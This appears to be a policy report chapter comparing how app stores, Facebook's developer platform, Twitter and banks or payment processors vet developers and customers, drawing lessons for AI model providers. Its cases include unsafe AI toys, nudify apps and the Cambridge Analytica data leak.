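By late 2026, retailers were doing some of the checking that model providers had not. In November, NBC News bought Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, on Amazon. Its maker, Contixo, advertised "safe roleplay" for children as young as 3. When NBC's testers asked about historical atrocities, the cat described gang rape and executions in graphic detail, according to Tangermann's *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (2026). Contixo says on its website that the cat runs on ChatGPT, though Antipov notes that the exact model is unknown. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the toy after NBC contacted them.

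Amazon followed in early December and removed toys from at least eight brands, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys, much as app stores review finished apps. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares this requirement to the screening Amazon might apply to fire extinguishers and life jackets. Walmart blocks children's AI toys that lack the certification it requires.

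A shop can inspect the finished toy, including its camera, without knowing whose API account it uses. But taking the toy off sale doesn't affect the ones children already have. A model provider that knows the account can block them all from the model at once.

Just before Christmas, Amazon also removed Miko's robot, which was among the better performers. PIRG's researchers noted that the Miko 3 had become less likely to protest when they ended a conversation, and that parents could turn off its chatbot. Miko says that PIRG's report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. If so, Amazon removed one of the safest products along with some of the worst. Meanwhile, Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay said that "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks".

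State lawmakers have gone further. In September 2026, California enacted a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, starting on January 1, 2027. New York followed on November 24 with a five-year moratorium on certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, starting on February 22, 2027. Under these laws, regulators don't have to tell good toys from bad, but toymakers who had made good ones are penalized too. The laws apply to toys, so they presumably wouldn't cover a company that put the same chatbot into a children's phone app.

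## App review and developer identity checks in mobile app stores

Apple and Google have vetted software developers for much longer than any AI company has. Apple has run its App Store since 2008 and reviews every app in it. Google reviews the apps in Google Play, the official store on Android phones. Both companies also check the developers. Anyone can download the approved apps and test them.

### From enrolment to appeal

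A developer first enrols with the store. Apple refused more than 138,000 enrolments in 2025 and admitted about 306,000 new developers, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Gadget Hacks reports that Google Play has required developers to verify their identity since July 2023.

After the developer submits the app, Apple's software looks for malicious patterns, compares the app with others, and flags suspicious changes in updates, so human reviewers can focus on doubtful cases. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and its human reviewers use generative AI to find malicious patterns faster.

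If Apple rejects an app, the developer can fix it and resubmit it. Apple also reviews updates, and it rejected nearly 800,000 of them in 2025. Google keeps rechecking apps after publication, and both companies remove apps that turn out to break the rules. Apple's decisions can go from its App Review team to its lawyers and then to an Executive Review Board of senior leaders, according to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*. Developers can appeal if Apple removes their app or closes their account.

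### What the yearly figures measure

Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.09 million, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It also removed 166,899 apps and closed 193,035 developer accounts, nearly all of them for fraud. Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps from Play in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts (Google, 2026). It did not report how many apps it reviewed, so its rejection rate can't be calculated from these figures.

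These counts are a poor measure of harm prevented. About 65% of Apple's rejections cited its performance rules, which cover faults such as crashes, and only 7% cited its safety rules. Apple also counts submissions rather than apps, so a harmless app rejected three times for crashing adds three rejections to the total. The apps Apple removed include 72,271 that it cleared out because they were outdated.

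Google's totals are just as hard to interpret. It blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023, 2.36 million in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, while its account bans fell from 333,000 to 158,000 to 80,000, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports Google's explanation that its defences now deter people from trying to publish bad apps. That may be right, but these totals would also fall if Google had become worse at spotting bad apps, and Google could have credited a rise to better detection.

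To estimate how much harm app review prevents, we would need to know what the rejected apps would have done to people, which nobody can observe. But outsiders can measure what gets through review.

### Unwanted apps on 12 million phones

In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020) used logs from 12 million Android devices belonging to a security company's customers, collected between June and September 2019. The logs usually recorded which program had installed each app, so the researchers could compare Google Play with other sources. They counted an app file as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it. Some of these files were malware, such as programs that steal banking details, but more were nuisances, such as apps with aggressive advertising.

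| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of the source's app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Package installers (mostly manual installs) | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

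Google Play supplied most of the unwanted apps because it supplied most apps overall. A file from another store was about five times as likely to be unwanted as a file from Play. The ratio falls to about 2.4 when installs are counted instead of files. A manual install was roughly 20 times as likely to be unwanted as an install from Play, though some people who installed apps manually may have knowingly chosen ones that antivirus programs flag.

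Other stores varied a lot. Amazon's was almost as clean as Play, with 0.7% of files unwanted, while Huawei's had 11.7%.

All these percentages are probably too low, because the researchers had antivirus results for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as clean. The comparison also can't show how much of the difference is due to Play's review. People with shady apps may go elsewhere because they expect Play to reject the apps, which protects Play's users but not people who get their apps from other sources.

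Two developers in the study show how unwanted apps got past Play's checks. iMobLife made mindfulness apps and apps that promise to speed up a phone, and distributed them through many developer accounts under different company names. If Google had closed one account, the apps in the others could have stayed. CamScanner, a popular app in Play, contained malware that its developers said had come with another company's advertising software. Checking the developers' identity would not have revealed the malware. The same family of malware was on 680,000 of the devices in the study.

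### Apps that undress people

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a nude or sexualised image. Google bans apps that claim to undress people, and Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material". But *Broken Promises*, a January 2026 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, identified 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could make such images; 38 apps were in both stores. The group tested each app by uploading AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist and asking it to undress them or put a woman's face on a nude body.

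Together, the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. Many people must have used them for ordinary pictures, so the downloads don't measure abuse, and some of the apps counted would only show a person in a bikini. But many produced nudity, some from just a short typed request. After the group shared its list, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31.

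In April, the Tech Transparency Project tested the top ten results for seven search terms, including "nudify", "face swap" and "deepfake". Its report, *Dangerous by Design*, found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's results and 20 of 49 in Google's could digitally undress women. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps. Most of the searches were meant to find these apps, so the combined rate of 40% does not apply to photo apps in general.

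For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched both stores only for "face swap", a much more innocent term. They used four pairs of AI-generated images to test the 155 apps that worked and let users supply both pictures. They found no safeguard against nude images in 70% of these apps (80% of Apple's and 59% of Google's). Another 16 apps refused some attempts but not all, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*.

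None of the apps described itself as a nudify app. A reviewer who read the description and swapped two friends' faces would have found nothing wrong. The reviewer has to test the app with a nude picture to find the problem, and that takes a few minutes. Apple and Google could run this test on every face-swap app they list, so the number of submissions is a weak excuse for missing so many nudify apps.

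Many of the developers were probably careless rather than malicious. Bizo Mobile, a Polish company whose dress-up app had produced a nude image, agreed that "the app should not behave in this way" and released an Android update. But Magic AI, which Google advertised in its search results, had a feature labelled "AI remove clothes" that even minimal testing would have caught.

### How an app changes after approval

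Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 because their developers had changed them after review to commit fraud. Apple's example is a puzzle or calculator app that it approved as harmless before the developer changed it.

A developer can change what an app does after approval without submitting an update. Suppose a calculator app loads its opening screen from the developer's server. During the review, the server sends a calculator. A week after approval, it starts sending a page that invites people to deposit money in a fake investment fund. The file on the phone is still the one Apple approved, so Apple has no new version to review. The server could also keep sending the calculator to anyone who seems to be a reviewer. Apple can't simply forbid apps to take instructions from a server, because honest developers routinely use them to change prices or switch off faulty features.

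AI apps depend on servers even more. The phone often only uploads a photo and displays the result, while a model on a server makes the image. The developer can replace the model or loosen its filter at any time. When the Tech Transparency Project retested two apps in April, DreamFace and RemakeFace, they no longer produced nudes but still put women in bikinis. Those changes were improvements, but a developer could just as easily remove a filter after the app passes review, and the store could only find out by testing the app again.

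### Identity checks without app review

Google is extending identity checks to Android apps distributed outside its Play store. Its developer verification rule requires the developers of these apps to register with Google and prove who they are. Google doesn't put the apps through Play's review, though its scanner, Play Protect, still looks for malware on the phone. The rule is therefore a fairly good test of what identity checks achieve by themselves.

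Android's developer verification rule took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, where apps from participating stores must now come from verified developers (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). It extends to the rest of the world in January 2027 (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). As of early December 2026, the rule did not yet cover every source of apps, though Google intends it to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

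Users can still install an unverified app through what Google calls the "advanced flow", which involves several steps and a 24-hour wait. The wait presumably helps against scammers who hurry someone into installing an app during a phone call. Google also offers students and hobbyists a free account that requires no government ID but limits their apps to 20 devices (Google, 2026). The verification requirement doesn't apply to apps that employers install on phones they manage, apps installed with Android's developer tools, or phones without Google's certification.

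Google argues that anonymity lets malicious developers return under a new name each time it catches them. It also points out that Play Protect found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play in 2025, but that figure doesn't show that identity checks would stop them.

The 2019 data supports Google's premise that apps from outside Play are riskier. But Play was already much cleaner than most other sources four years before it began verifying identities, so verification can't explain that gap. Google's account bans fell by about three quarters between 2023 and 2025, as we would expect if banned developers found it harder to come back. However, the number of blocked apps rose slightly in 2024, and Google partly credits compulsory pre-review checks and testing requirements for its recent results. Testers also found 55 nudify apps on Play more than two years after it began verifying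 developers.

Google could get better evidence by comparing malware in the four countries with malware in similar countries that don't have the rule yet, for example by comparing Singapore with Malaysia. It would have only about three months to do this before the rule launches worldwide in January.

### F-Droid's objections

F-Droid, an app store for free and open-source software, checks developers' source code and builds the finished apps from it. It also refuses apps that track people or carry invasive advertising. F-Droid already reviews apps in a way that Google's rule does not, but the rule could still put it out of business.

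F-Droid says it can't make its volunteers and other developers register with Google, and that it can't register their apps for them because that would in effect take over the developers' right to distribute their own work (*F-Droid says Google's new sideloading restrictions will kill the project*). It also points out that Play carries bad apps despite its checks. F-Droid calls the registration rule monopolistic because it would make Google the gatekeeper for every Android store, including its competitors' (Android Authority, *Google's new rules could wipe out sideloading and alternative app stores*, 2025).

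The Keep Android Open campaign's claim that users will have "no opt-out" is an exaggeration as long as the advanced flow exists. *Google Unveils Its "Advanced Flow" for Unverified Third-Party App Installation* reports F-Droid's response that Google delivers the flow through Google Play Services, which it can update without changing Android itself, and so could restrict or remove the flow at any time. This objection still holds, but F-Droid's complaint that the flow existed only as a blog post and mock-ups is now out of date.

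Some developers can't safely give their names. Registration links a developer's legal identity to their software, and Gadget Hacks notes that courts could demand the record, hackers could leak it, or Google could share it with hostile authorities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns, "When you set up a gate, you invite authorities to use it."

Apple's record in Russia supports this warning. Apple removed seven apps there in 2022, 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026). The Russian investigative outlet iStories believes they were mainly VPNs, which people use to get around censorship. Google's rule only creates a register of developers, which is different from removing apps, but the register would give a government a list of names to request and one company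 to pressure.

### What review costs honest developers

In 2025 Apple approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected, or 18% of its rejections. Each needed at least one more round of review. We can't count them all as false refusals, because many developers presumably fixed a real fault, which gave users a better app. The number also leaves out developers who gave up after a rejection.

The rules are vague enough for reasonable reviewers to disagree. Apple, for example, bans apps that are "just plain creepy". The Tech Transparency Project thought bikini templates in the app Reface broke Google's rules, but Reface's lawyer said Google had investigated and found the app "in full compliance". Google Play rated RemakeFace as suitable for all ages, while the App Store rated it 17+. Google says an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets Play's ratings. Because of such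 inconsistency, a developer who copies an approved app's features may still be rejected.

Appeals to Apple rarely succeed. In 2025, developers filed 26,305 appeals against app removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It restored 499 accounts after 10,127 appeals, about 5%, compared with roughly 10% for Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026. Apple says most of the appeals came from developers it had removed for fraud or illegality. This is plausible, but Apple is judging its own decisions, so a low success rate could mean that it makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them. According to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, a separate complaints system required by EU law received only 48 complaints in a year, and Apple took about four days to deal with each.

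Both companies also take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps, so they gain if developers can't easily sell elsewhere. In a single month, Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside its store and approved alternatives. This partly protects against malware and piracy, as Apple says, but it also protects Apple's commission.

The same commission gives the stores a reason to be lenient with apps that make money. At the full 30%, their share of the nudify apps' revenue would be about $35 million, which is tiny for Apple and Google, so neglect seems more likely than greed to explain any leniency here. Still, an independent reviewer would have neither incentive.

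### From phone apps to model APIs

A model provider can't copy most of an app store's review process, because the store gets a file that a reviewer can install, while the provider sees only a developer's requests. OpenAI can test the plugins it lists inside ChatGPT, but it would have to find everything else that developers build on its API before it could test it. Facebook had a similar difficulty with apps that ran on their developers' own servers.

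App stores also have more power over developers than model providers do. A developer who wants to reach Android users can hardly avoid the store that supplied 87% of installs in the 2019 data. A developer who dislikes one model provider's review can switch to another, often without the product's users noticing. A provider that imposed Apple's level of scrutiny on every product would probably lose customers to providers that didn't.

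But model providers can see the requests an app sends to their models, and stores can't. In April, the Tech Transparency Project tested Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, an iPhone app that Apple had approved. The app warned that xAI, which makes the Grok model, might process uploaded pictures. When the testers uploaded a picture of a woman and typed "Show this person topless", the app generated the image. The app's developer, Masaki Matsushita, said that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and tightened its settings.

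Apple's reviewers could have discovered that the app would undress women in pictures only if they had thought to try it. xAI's model processed both the picture and the request, so xAI could have blocked the image without knowing anything about the app. xAI's own Grok app refused to undress women in the same round of tests. Applying the same refusal to its API would have protected people from every app built on Grok, including those that no store had reviewed.

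## Facebook's developer platform and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook opened its Platform to outside developers in 2007 but did not start reviewing their requests for data until 2014. The Platform is a set of tools, including an API, for building games, quizzes and other apps that connect to the social network. Like a model provider, Facebook saw little of these apps beyond the requests they sent. But it answered with personal data about the apps' users and, for years, those users' friends.

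### From open access to app review

At first, developers could get almost everything about a user and the user's friends by default, and nobody told users what data an app took, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc. by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2019). In 2009, the Canadian commissioner asked Facebook to stop giving apps data about people who hadn't installed them. Facebook declined and instead offered a permission screen, which from 2010 listed the kinds of data an app wanted and required the user to agree before installing it. Agreeing also released data about the user's friends, who saw no such screen. Friends could opt out only through a setting on a separate page, and very few did.

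Facebook generally didn't vet developers before giving them this data, according to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). The complaint followed an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. A developer ticked a box to accept Facebook's rules. Software tested whether the link to the app's privacy policy worked, but Facebook didn't check the policy's contents. The Platform had more than 36 million apps in 2012.

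For part of 2009, Facebook also sold a "Verified Apps" badge for $375, or $175 for students and nonprofits, and awarded it to about 254 apps. Facebook told users that these apps had passed a detailed review. The FTC alleged that Facebook had done no more to check their security than it did for any other app. A badge given without a review is worse than no badge, because it gives users a reason to trust an app that nobody has examined.

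In September 2013, Facebook audited a set of apps and found that one had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 per monthly user. An employee commented that Facebook was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

On April 30, 2014, Facebook announced that new apps could no longer collect data about a user's friends, apart from a list of friends who used the same app. It also introduced App Review, which required developers who wanted more than a user's public profile, email address and that list to justify the request and explain how the data would improve the app. Over the next four years, Facebook received 590,827 requests, rejected 51% of them outright and approved 45% in full. The high rejection rate suggests that many developers were used to asking for data they didn't need, though some of the rejected requests may have been justified.

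Facebook let existing apps keep their old access for another year, so that developers whose apps relied on friends' data had time to rebuild them. But these were the apps Facebook had never reviewed. More than two dozen companies kept access to friends' data after the year ended, under private arrangements that in some cases lasted until June 2018.

### Kogan's personality quiz

In November 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, put a personality quiz on the Platform. He later named it "thisisyourdigitallife". He told Facebook that the results were for academic research. He paid many of the quiz takers $3 or $4, and a screenshot he later gave Facebook suggests he also promised them, "We will never share your data with companies."

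When someone installed the quiz, Facebook sent Kogan that person's public profile, birth date, current city, liked pages and list of friends. For a small share of installers, it also sent posts and private messages. For each friend who hadn't opted out, it sent the public profile and, depending on the friend's settings, the birth date, city and liked pages. About 300,000 people installed the app. Facebook estimated that this may have disclosed the data of up to 87 million friends, or about 290 per installer. In Canada, 272 people installed it, and the app may have received data on 622,000 Canadians.

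The liked pages were valuable because Cambridge researchers had developed an algorithm that predicted personality from them, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix* explains. SCL, a British company, wanted to use this research to target voters through its subsidiary Cambridge Analytica. In BloombergQuint's *Facebook app developer Kogan defends his actions with user data*, Kogan said that SCL approached him around 2013, and that he then formed a company, renamed the app and changed its privacy terms from academic to commercial. He gave SCL personality profiles and some of the underlying data for about 30 million Americans. SCL combined these with data from other sources to target individuals with political messages. Kogan also passed data, or results derived from it, to the company Eunoia Technologies and a neuroscience laboratory in Toronto.

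Facebook had a good chance to stop Kogan early. On May 6, 2014, a week after the company announced App Review, he asked to keep his quiz's existing access and add much more, including users' religious views, photos and messages. Facebook refused the next day because the quiz didn't use the data to improve the user's experience. Kogan had openly described the quiz as a research app, which was enough to fail it even though Facebook had not discovered his arrangement with SCL. A developer who claimed to need friends' likes for a feature that compared friends' personalities might have passed.

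The refusal didn't affect the data Kogan was already getting. Facebook's rules already told developers to request only the data their apps needed and to use friends' data only within the app, so the grounds for refusal also suggested that the live quiz was breaking the rules. Facebook told the Canadian regulators that its reviewers had assessed the new request, not how the app was operating. In July 2014, Kogan deleted the statement in the app's description that he would not use the data commercially. Facebook left the app running, and the app collected friends' data until May 2015.

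Facebook argued that reading the privacy policies of all the apps on its Platform would be "too costly", which is believable for tens of millions of apps. But in 2014 only about 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data on a given day. At an hour per app, about seven people could have reviewed them all during the grace year. Facebook could easily have afforded the staff even if several times as many apps used the permission over the whole year.

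On December 11, 2015, The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica was using Kogan's data to target voters in the Republican presidential primaries. Six days later, Facebook banned the quiz and demanded that Kogan and everyone with whom he had shared the data delete it, according to Facebook's letter to state attorneys general (2018). Facebook did not tell affected users until 2018, after further press reports had made the case a scandal.

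Facebook said that Kogan had lied to it, but acknowledged that he had obtained the data through the proper channels and broken the rules only by passing it on. Kogan replied that such data was mainly used to target people with advertisements anyway. He later settled an FTC case without admitting or denying the allegations. An identity check would not have helped, because Kogan was a university academic who used his own name.

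### Enforcement and advertising money

Because Facebook did so little screening before granting access, it depended on catching violations afterwards. It told the Canadian regulators that it had taken about 6 million enforcement actions against 5.8 million apps between August 2012 and July 2018, but 3.8 million of those apps had fewer than ten downloads. Facebook could not say how many of the actions concerned privacy rather than other violations, such as misuse of its trademarks.

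Facebook's staff regularly reviewed the 500 most used apps, which accounted for half of all app use. They also looked at apps that were growing fast or drawing complaints. Kogan's quiz had too few users to be in the top 500, and its users' friends, whose data it took, could not complain about an app they had never heard of. The number of people whose data an app received would have been a better guide to the risk than its number of users.

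The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook considered how much a developer benefited it financially when deciding how severely and how quickly to punish violations. According to the department, Facebook also considered a plan in 2013 to cut off data access for developers that spent less than $250,000 on its mobile advertising and ask the rest to confirm that they needed the data.

Spending on advertising doesn't show that an app needs its users' work histories, and a large developer can usually do more damage with the data than a small one. One could still defend the $250,000 threshold because a large advertiser is probably a real business with something to lose. The FTC announced in July 2019 that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle the case, so no trial tested these allegations.

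Canada's courts are still deciding how much checking the law required of Facebook. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against the company in 2024. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal on March 19, 2026 and reserved judgment, according to CIPPIC (2026), an internet law clinic. One question in the appeal is how closely a company must monitor the third parties it discloses personal data to, as Mondaq's *Privacy goes to the top court* explains.

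### The audit and the missing data

In March 2018, Facebook promised to investigate every app that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 changes. By August, it had investigated thousands of apps and suspended more than 400, according to *An Update on Our App Investigation* (Facebook, 2018). A year later, Facebook's vice-president of product partnerships reported in *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* (Archibong, 2019) that the investigation had covered millions of apps and that the company had suspended tens of thousands.

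The tens of thousands of suspended apps belonged to only about 400 developers. Archibong cautioned that a suspension didn't necessarily mean an app was a threat. Many of the apps were tests that had never gone live, and Facebook suspended many because their developers hadn't answered its questions. It banned only a few apps completely. One was myPersonality, whose developers shared data with researchers and companies under weak protections and then refused an audit. Facebook decided to warn roughly 4 million people who had used the app. It also sued Rankwave, a South Korean analytics company, for failing to cooperate.

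Archibong said that Facebook had not confirmed any misuse beyond the cases it had already made public. This could mean that few developers misused the data, or that Facebook was unable to find out. The US complaint alleged that Facebook had no organised system for tracking the data it released, and so could not determine where most of it had gone or how developers had used it.

Facebook couldn't recall the data either. When an app requested someone's liked pages, Facebook's server sent a copy to the developer's server. The developer could save that copy, move it to a laptop or sell it. If Facebook then cut off the app, new requests would fail, but earlier copies would remain, as would anything the developer had derived from them, such as a personality score.

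Facebook therefore had to ask people to delete the data and certify that they had. Kogan certified deletion in June 2016, and SCL gave its official certification in April 2017, 16 months after Facebook banned the app. A certificate may help Facebook sue someone who lied, but it can't show whether another copy exists.

### Twitter asks developers for their purpose

Twitter, which let developers read and post tweets through its API, tightened access a few months after Facebook did. From July 24, 2018, anyone who wanted API access had to apply and explain how they would use it, and Twitter checked whether that use complied with its policies, according to BNN Bloomberg (2018). Twitter also announced that it had removed more than 143,000 apps between April and June. It had removed a similar number in the previous quarter and linked those apps to more than 130 million spammy tweets, according to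 Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Twitter tightens third-party app requirements, with over 140,000 booted this quarter* (2018).

These removals don't show whether asking developers for their purpose works, because Twitter made them before the new rule took effect. They are better evidence for monitoring, since a spam app has to post its spam on Twitter, where the company can see it, whereas Kogan misused his data where Facebook couldn't see it. The application form may still have deterred spammers who opened accounts in bulk, because writing a plausible purpose for each one takes time.

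The form could also put honest applicants at a disadvantage. Twitter's policies restricted the study of political beliefs and of racial and religious topics, so a scholar of political extremism who described a project truthfully might be refused. A spammer might avoid refusal by falsely claiming to be building a weather service.

### What researchers and small developers lost

*After the 'APIcalypse'* (2019), by the media scholar Axel Bruns, describes how these changes affected academics who studied social media. On April 4, 2018, Facebook closed Instagram's public API almost four months earlier than planned, without warning developers. The same day, it sharply reduced the data developers could get about events, groups and pages. Researchers had used such access to study hate speech, disinformation and elections.

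Netvizz, a widely used tool for collecting Facebook data, had to go through the new app review and failed for reasons Facebook didn't make clear. The tool's developer, Bernhard Rieder of the University of Amsterdam, stepped back from the project. Texifter, a company that sold Twitter data to scholars at prices they could afford, shut down its service in September 2018 after Twitter declined to renew its contract for academic use. Other companies still sold Twitter data, but mostly at prices and in forms that suited market research.

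Many of the small developers who lost access had probably abandoned their apps. Facebook cut off hundreds of thousands of inactive apps that hadn't been submitted for review by August 1, 2018, according to *An Update on Facebook App Review* (Archibong, 2018). Facebook started the review itself for apps still in use, which spared some developers who had missed the deadline. Twitter's later changes did more damage to working products. Twitterrific, an app for reading Twitter, could no longer refresh its timeline automatically or send push notifications.

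In 2023, Twitter (soon renamed X) and Reddit began charging for much of the API access they had given away. The two companies' access changes hurt developers who had built services on the data, as well as academics, according to the University of Bath's *Study warns API restrictions by social media platforms threaten research*. Researchers can no longer use X data to study individuals' health or political affiliation, and Reddit prohibits using its users' data for machine learning. Charging for access is also a poor way to screen for bad intentions, because a profitable spam business can pay more easily than a doctoral student can.

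The platforms reply that they had to protect their users. Archibong wrote in 2019 that people needed to know Facebook was protecting their privacy. He said that removing some APIs and hiring more investigators would let Facebook review every active app with access to more than basic data once a year. Twitter said it wanted to support developers who followed its policies while reducing the impact of "bad actors", according to *Twitter curbs access for 143,000 apps in new crackdown* (2018).

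Bruns, who writes openly as an advocate for researchers, accepts that some of the changes may have improved privacy. But he suspects the platforms of using the scandal to escape scrutiny, and he still called it "a convenient excuse" in a keynote summarised in *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse* (2026). The timing partly supports him, since in 2015 Facebook had already stopped most apps from collecting data the way Kogan had, and the APIs it cut in April 2018 mainly provided data on public activity.

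Bruns's case is weaker if it implies that academics should get easy access. Kogan was an academic, so an exemption based on a university post would have covered him, and myPersonality shared its data with researchers. Facebook could instead have reviewed each project and limited access to the data that project needed. This would have been slower but would have kept much of the public-interest research going. Facebook set up a scheme with the academic initiative Social Science One, but Bruns considers it an inadequate replacement for the APIs.

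### Personal data and model answers

Suspending a developer is more effective for a model provider than it was for Facebook, because the developer loses access to the model and has no copy of it. A provider that takes a month to notice a bad developer has allowed a month of misuse. Facebook let Kogan collect friends' data for 18 months, and banning him did not stop people from using the data he had already collected.

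Developers keep the answers they receive. A tutoring company can't do much with last month's explanations of fractions, but someone who wants working malware may need only one answer. This is another reason, besides base rates, to save strict checks for dangerous capabilities. If a single answer could do lasting harm, the provider has to check the customer before sending it, as Facebook should have done before it sent users' data to Kogan.

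## Customer checks at banks and payment processors

Facebook could decide for itself how closely to check a developer such as Kogan, but in most countries the law requires banks to find out who their customers are and to report anyone they suspect of moving criminal money. The United States began imposing these duties with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and more than 180 countries have since committed to standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. Researchers have tested the resulting know-your-customer (KYC) checks by emailing thousands of firms and banks while posing as prospective customers.

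### From opening an account to reporting a suspicion

Suppose a company called Harbour Parts wants an account at a US bank. The bank first identifies the company by collecting its registration papers, address and tax number, and checking the ID of the person who signs the forms.

Next, the bank looks for the beneficial owners. Under a 2016 US rule, it generally has to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it. Owners often hold their shares through other companies, so the bank has to multiply the percentages at each level. If Ms Lind owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of Harbour Parts, she indirectly owns 30% and the bank must identify her. If she owned 40% of the holding company, her share would be 20% and the bank might never learn of her. An owner who wants to stay hidden can also pay someone to pose as the owner.

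The bank then compares all these names with government sanctions lists of people and companies it may not serve. Many people share a name with someone on a list, so an employee may also have to compare birth dates and addresses.

After that, the bank rates the customer's risk, based on factors such as its country, line of business and expected payments. For example, US bank examiners treat some offshore companies as higher risk because many offshore centres require little disclosure about owners, according to FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. If the bank rates Harbour Parts as high risk, it asks for more information, such as proof of where the company's money came from, and reviews the account more often. The FATF calls this the risk-based approach and puts it at the centre of its standards.

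Once the account is open, the bank uses software to monitor transactions. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, so the software also checks for customers who deposit $9,500 several days in a row to stay under that threshold. If an employee can't find an innocent explanation for the flagged activity, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, but it can keep the account open.

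A bank can report a weak suspicion to FinCEN without punishing anyone. An AI company has no equivalent agency to report to, so when it has a weak suspicion about a developer, it mostly has to choose between restricting the developer and doing nothing.

### Merchants and the sellers behind them

A shop that wants to take card payments goes through a similar procedure with a payment processor such as Stripe. The processor works with an acquirer, a bank that connects merchants to the card networks, mainly Visa and Mastercard.

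The processor checks what the shop sells as well as who owns it. It reads the website, compares the goods with its list of forbidden products, and asks how much the shop expects to sell. Suppose a florist tells the processor to expect orders of about $40, then starts taking $300 payments from abroad at night. The florist may be lending its account to a website that sells illegal pills, a practice processors call transaction laundering.

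Processors also have their own money at stake. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the cardholder's bank can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The shop is supposed to cover it, but if the shop has disappeared, the processor or acquirer pays, so processors often hold back part of a risky shop's takings for months. A model provider usually loses much less when a developer's product hurts someone, so it has a weaker financial reason to vet developers closely.

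Many sellers use a payment processor through a platform, such as an online craft market with 5,000 sellers. The market has the main contract with the processor, but the processor still requires and checks each seller's name, address, birth date and bank details. If one seller offers counterfeit handbags, the processor can freeze that seller's payouts without affecting the other 4,999 sellers.

Sellers on a craft marketplace are the nearest match to a developer's end users, but AI companies know much less about end users than payment processors know about sellers. OpenAI's safety identifiers, for example, are optional codes that don't name anyone. Sellers also have a good reason to give real details, because the processor needs a real bank account to pay them. A pupil using a homework app has no such reason, and would probably delete an app that asked for a passport. The craft marketplace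 is a better model for gateways and resellers, whose customers are developers with businesses to run.

### The list of terminated merchants

Mastercard runs MATCH, a shared list of merchants that acquirers have dropped. When an acquirer ends a merchant's contract for one of the listed reasons, such as fraud, illegal sales or too many chargebacks, it must add the business and its main owners to the list within days. Other acquirers must search the list before they sign up a new merchant. An entry stays for five years. Acquirers may still accept a listed merchant, but many refuse, and those that accept tend to charge more.

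Some of the reasons have precise definitions. For example, a merchant has excessive chargebacks if they exceed 1% of its Mastercard sales in a month and total at least $5,000. Others, such as breaking the network's rules, leave more to the acquirer's judgement.

Because the list names owners, a fraudster can't get around it just by registering a new company. But the list also makes mistakes much more harmful. A wrongly listed merchant generally has to persuade the acquirer that listed it to correct the entry, and that acquirer gains nothing by hurrying. Model providers would face the same problem if they shared their bans. If Anthropic added users to such a list as soon as it banned them, those who later won their appeals could lose access to every other provider while they waited.

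### Researchers pose as customers

*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested how easily criminals could buy an anonymous shell company, meaning a company with no real business and no traceable owner. Such a company can hold a bank account and hide the person who controls it. FATF standards therefore require that authorities be able to find the owner, which in practice depends on whether the firms that sell shell companies ask for ID.

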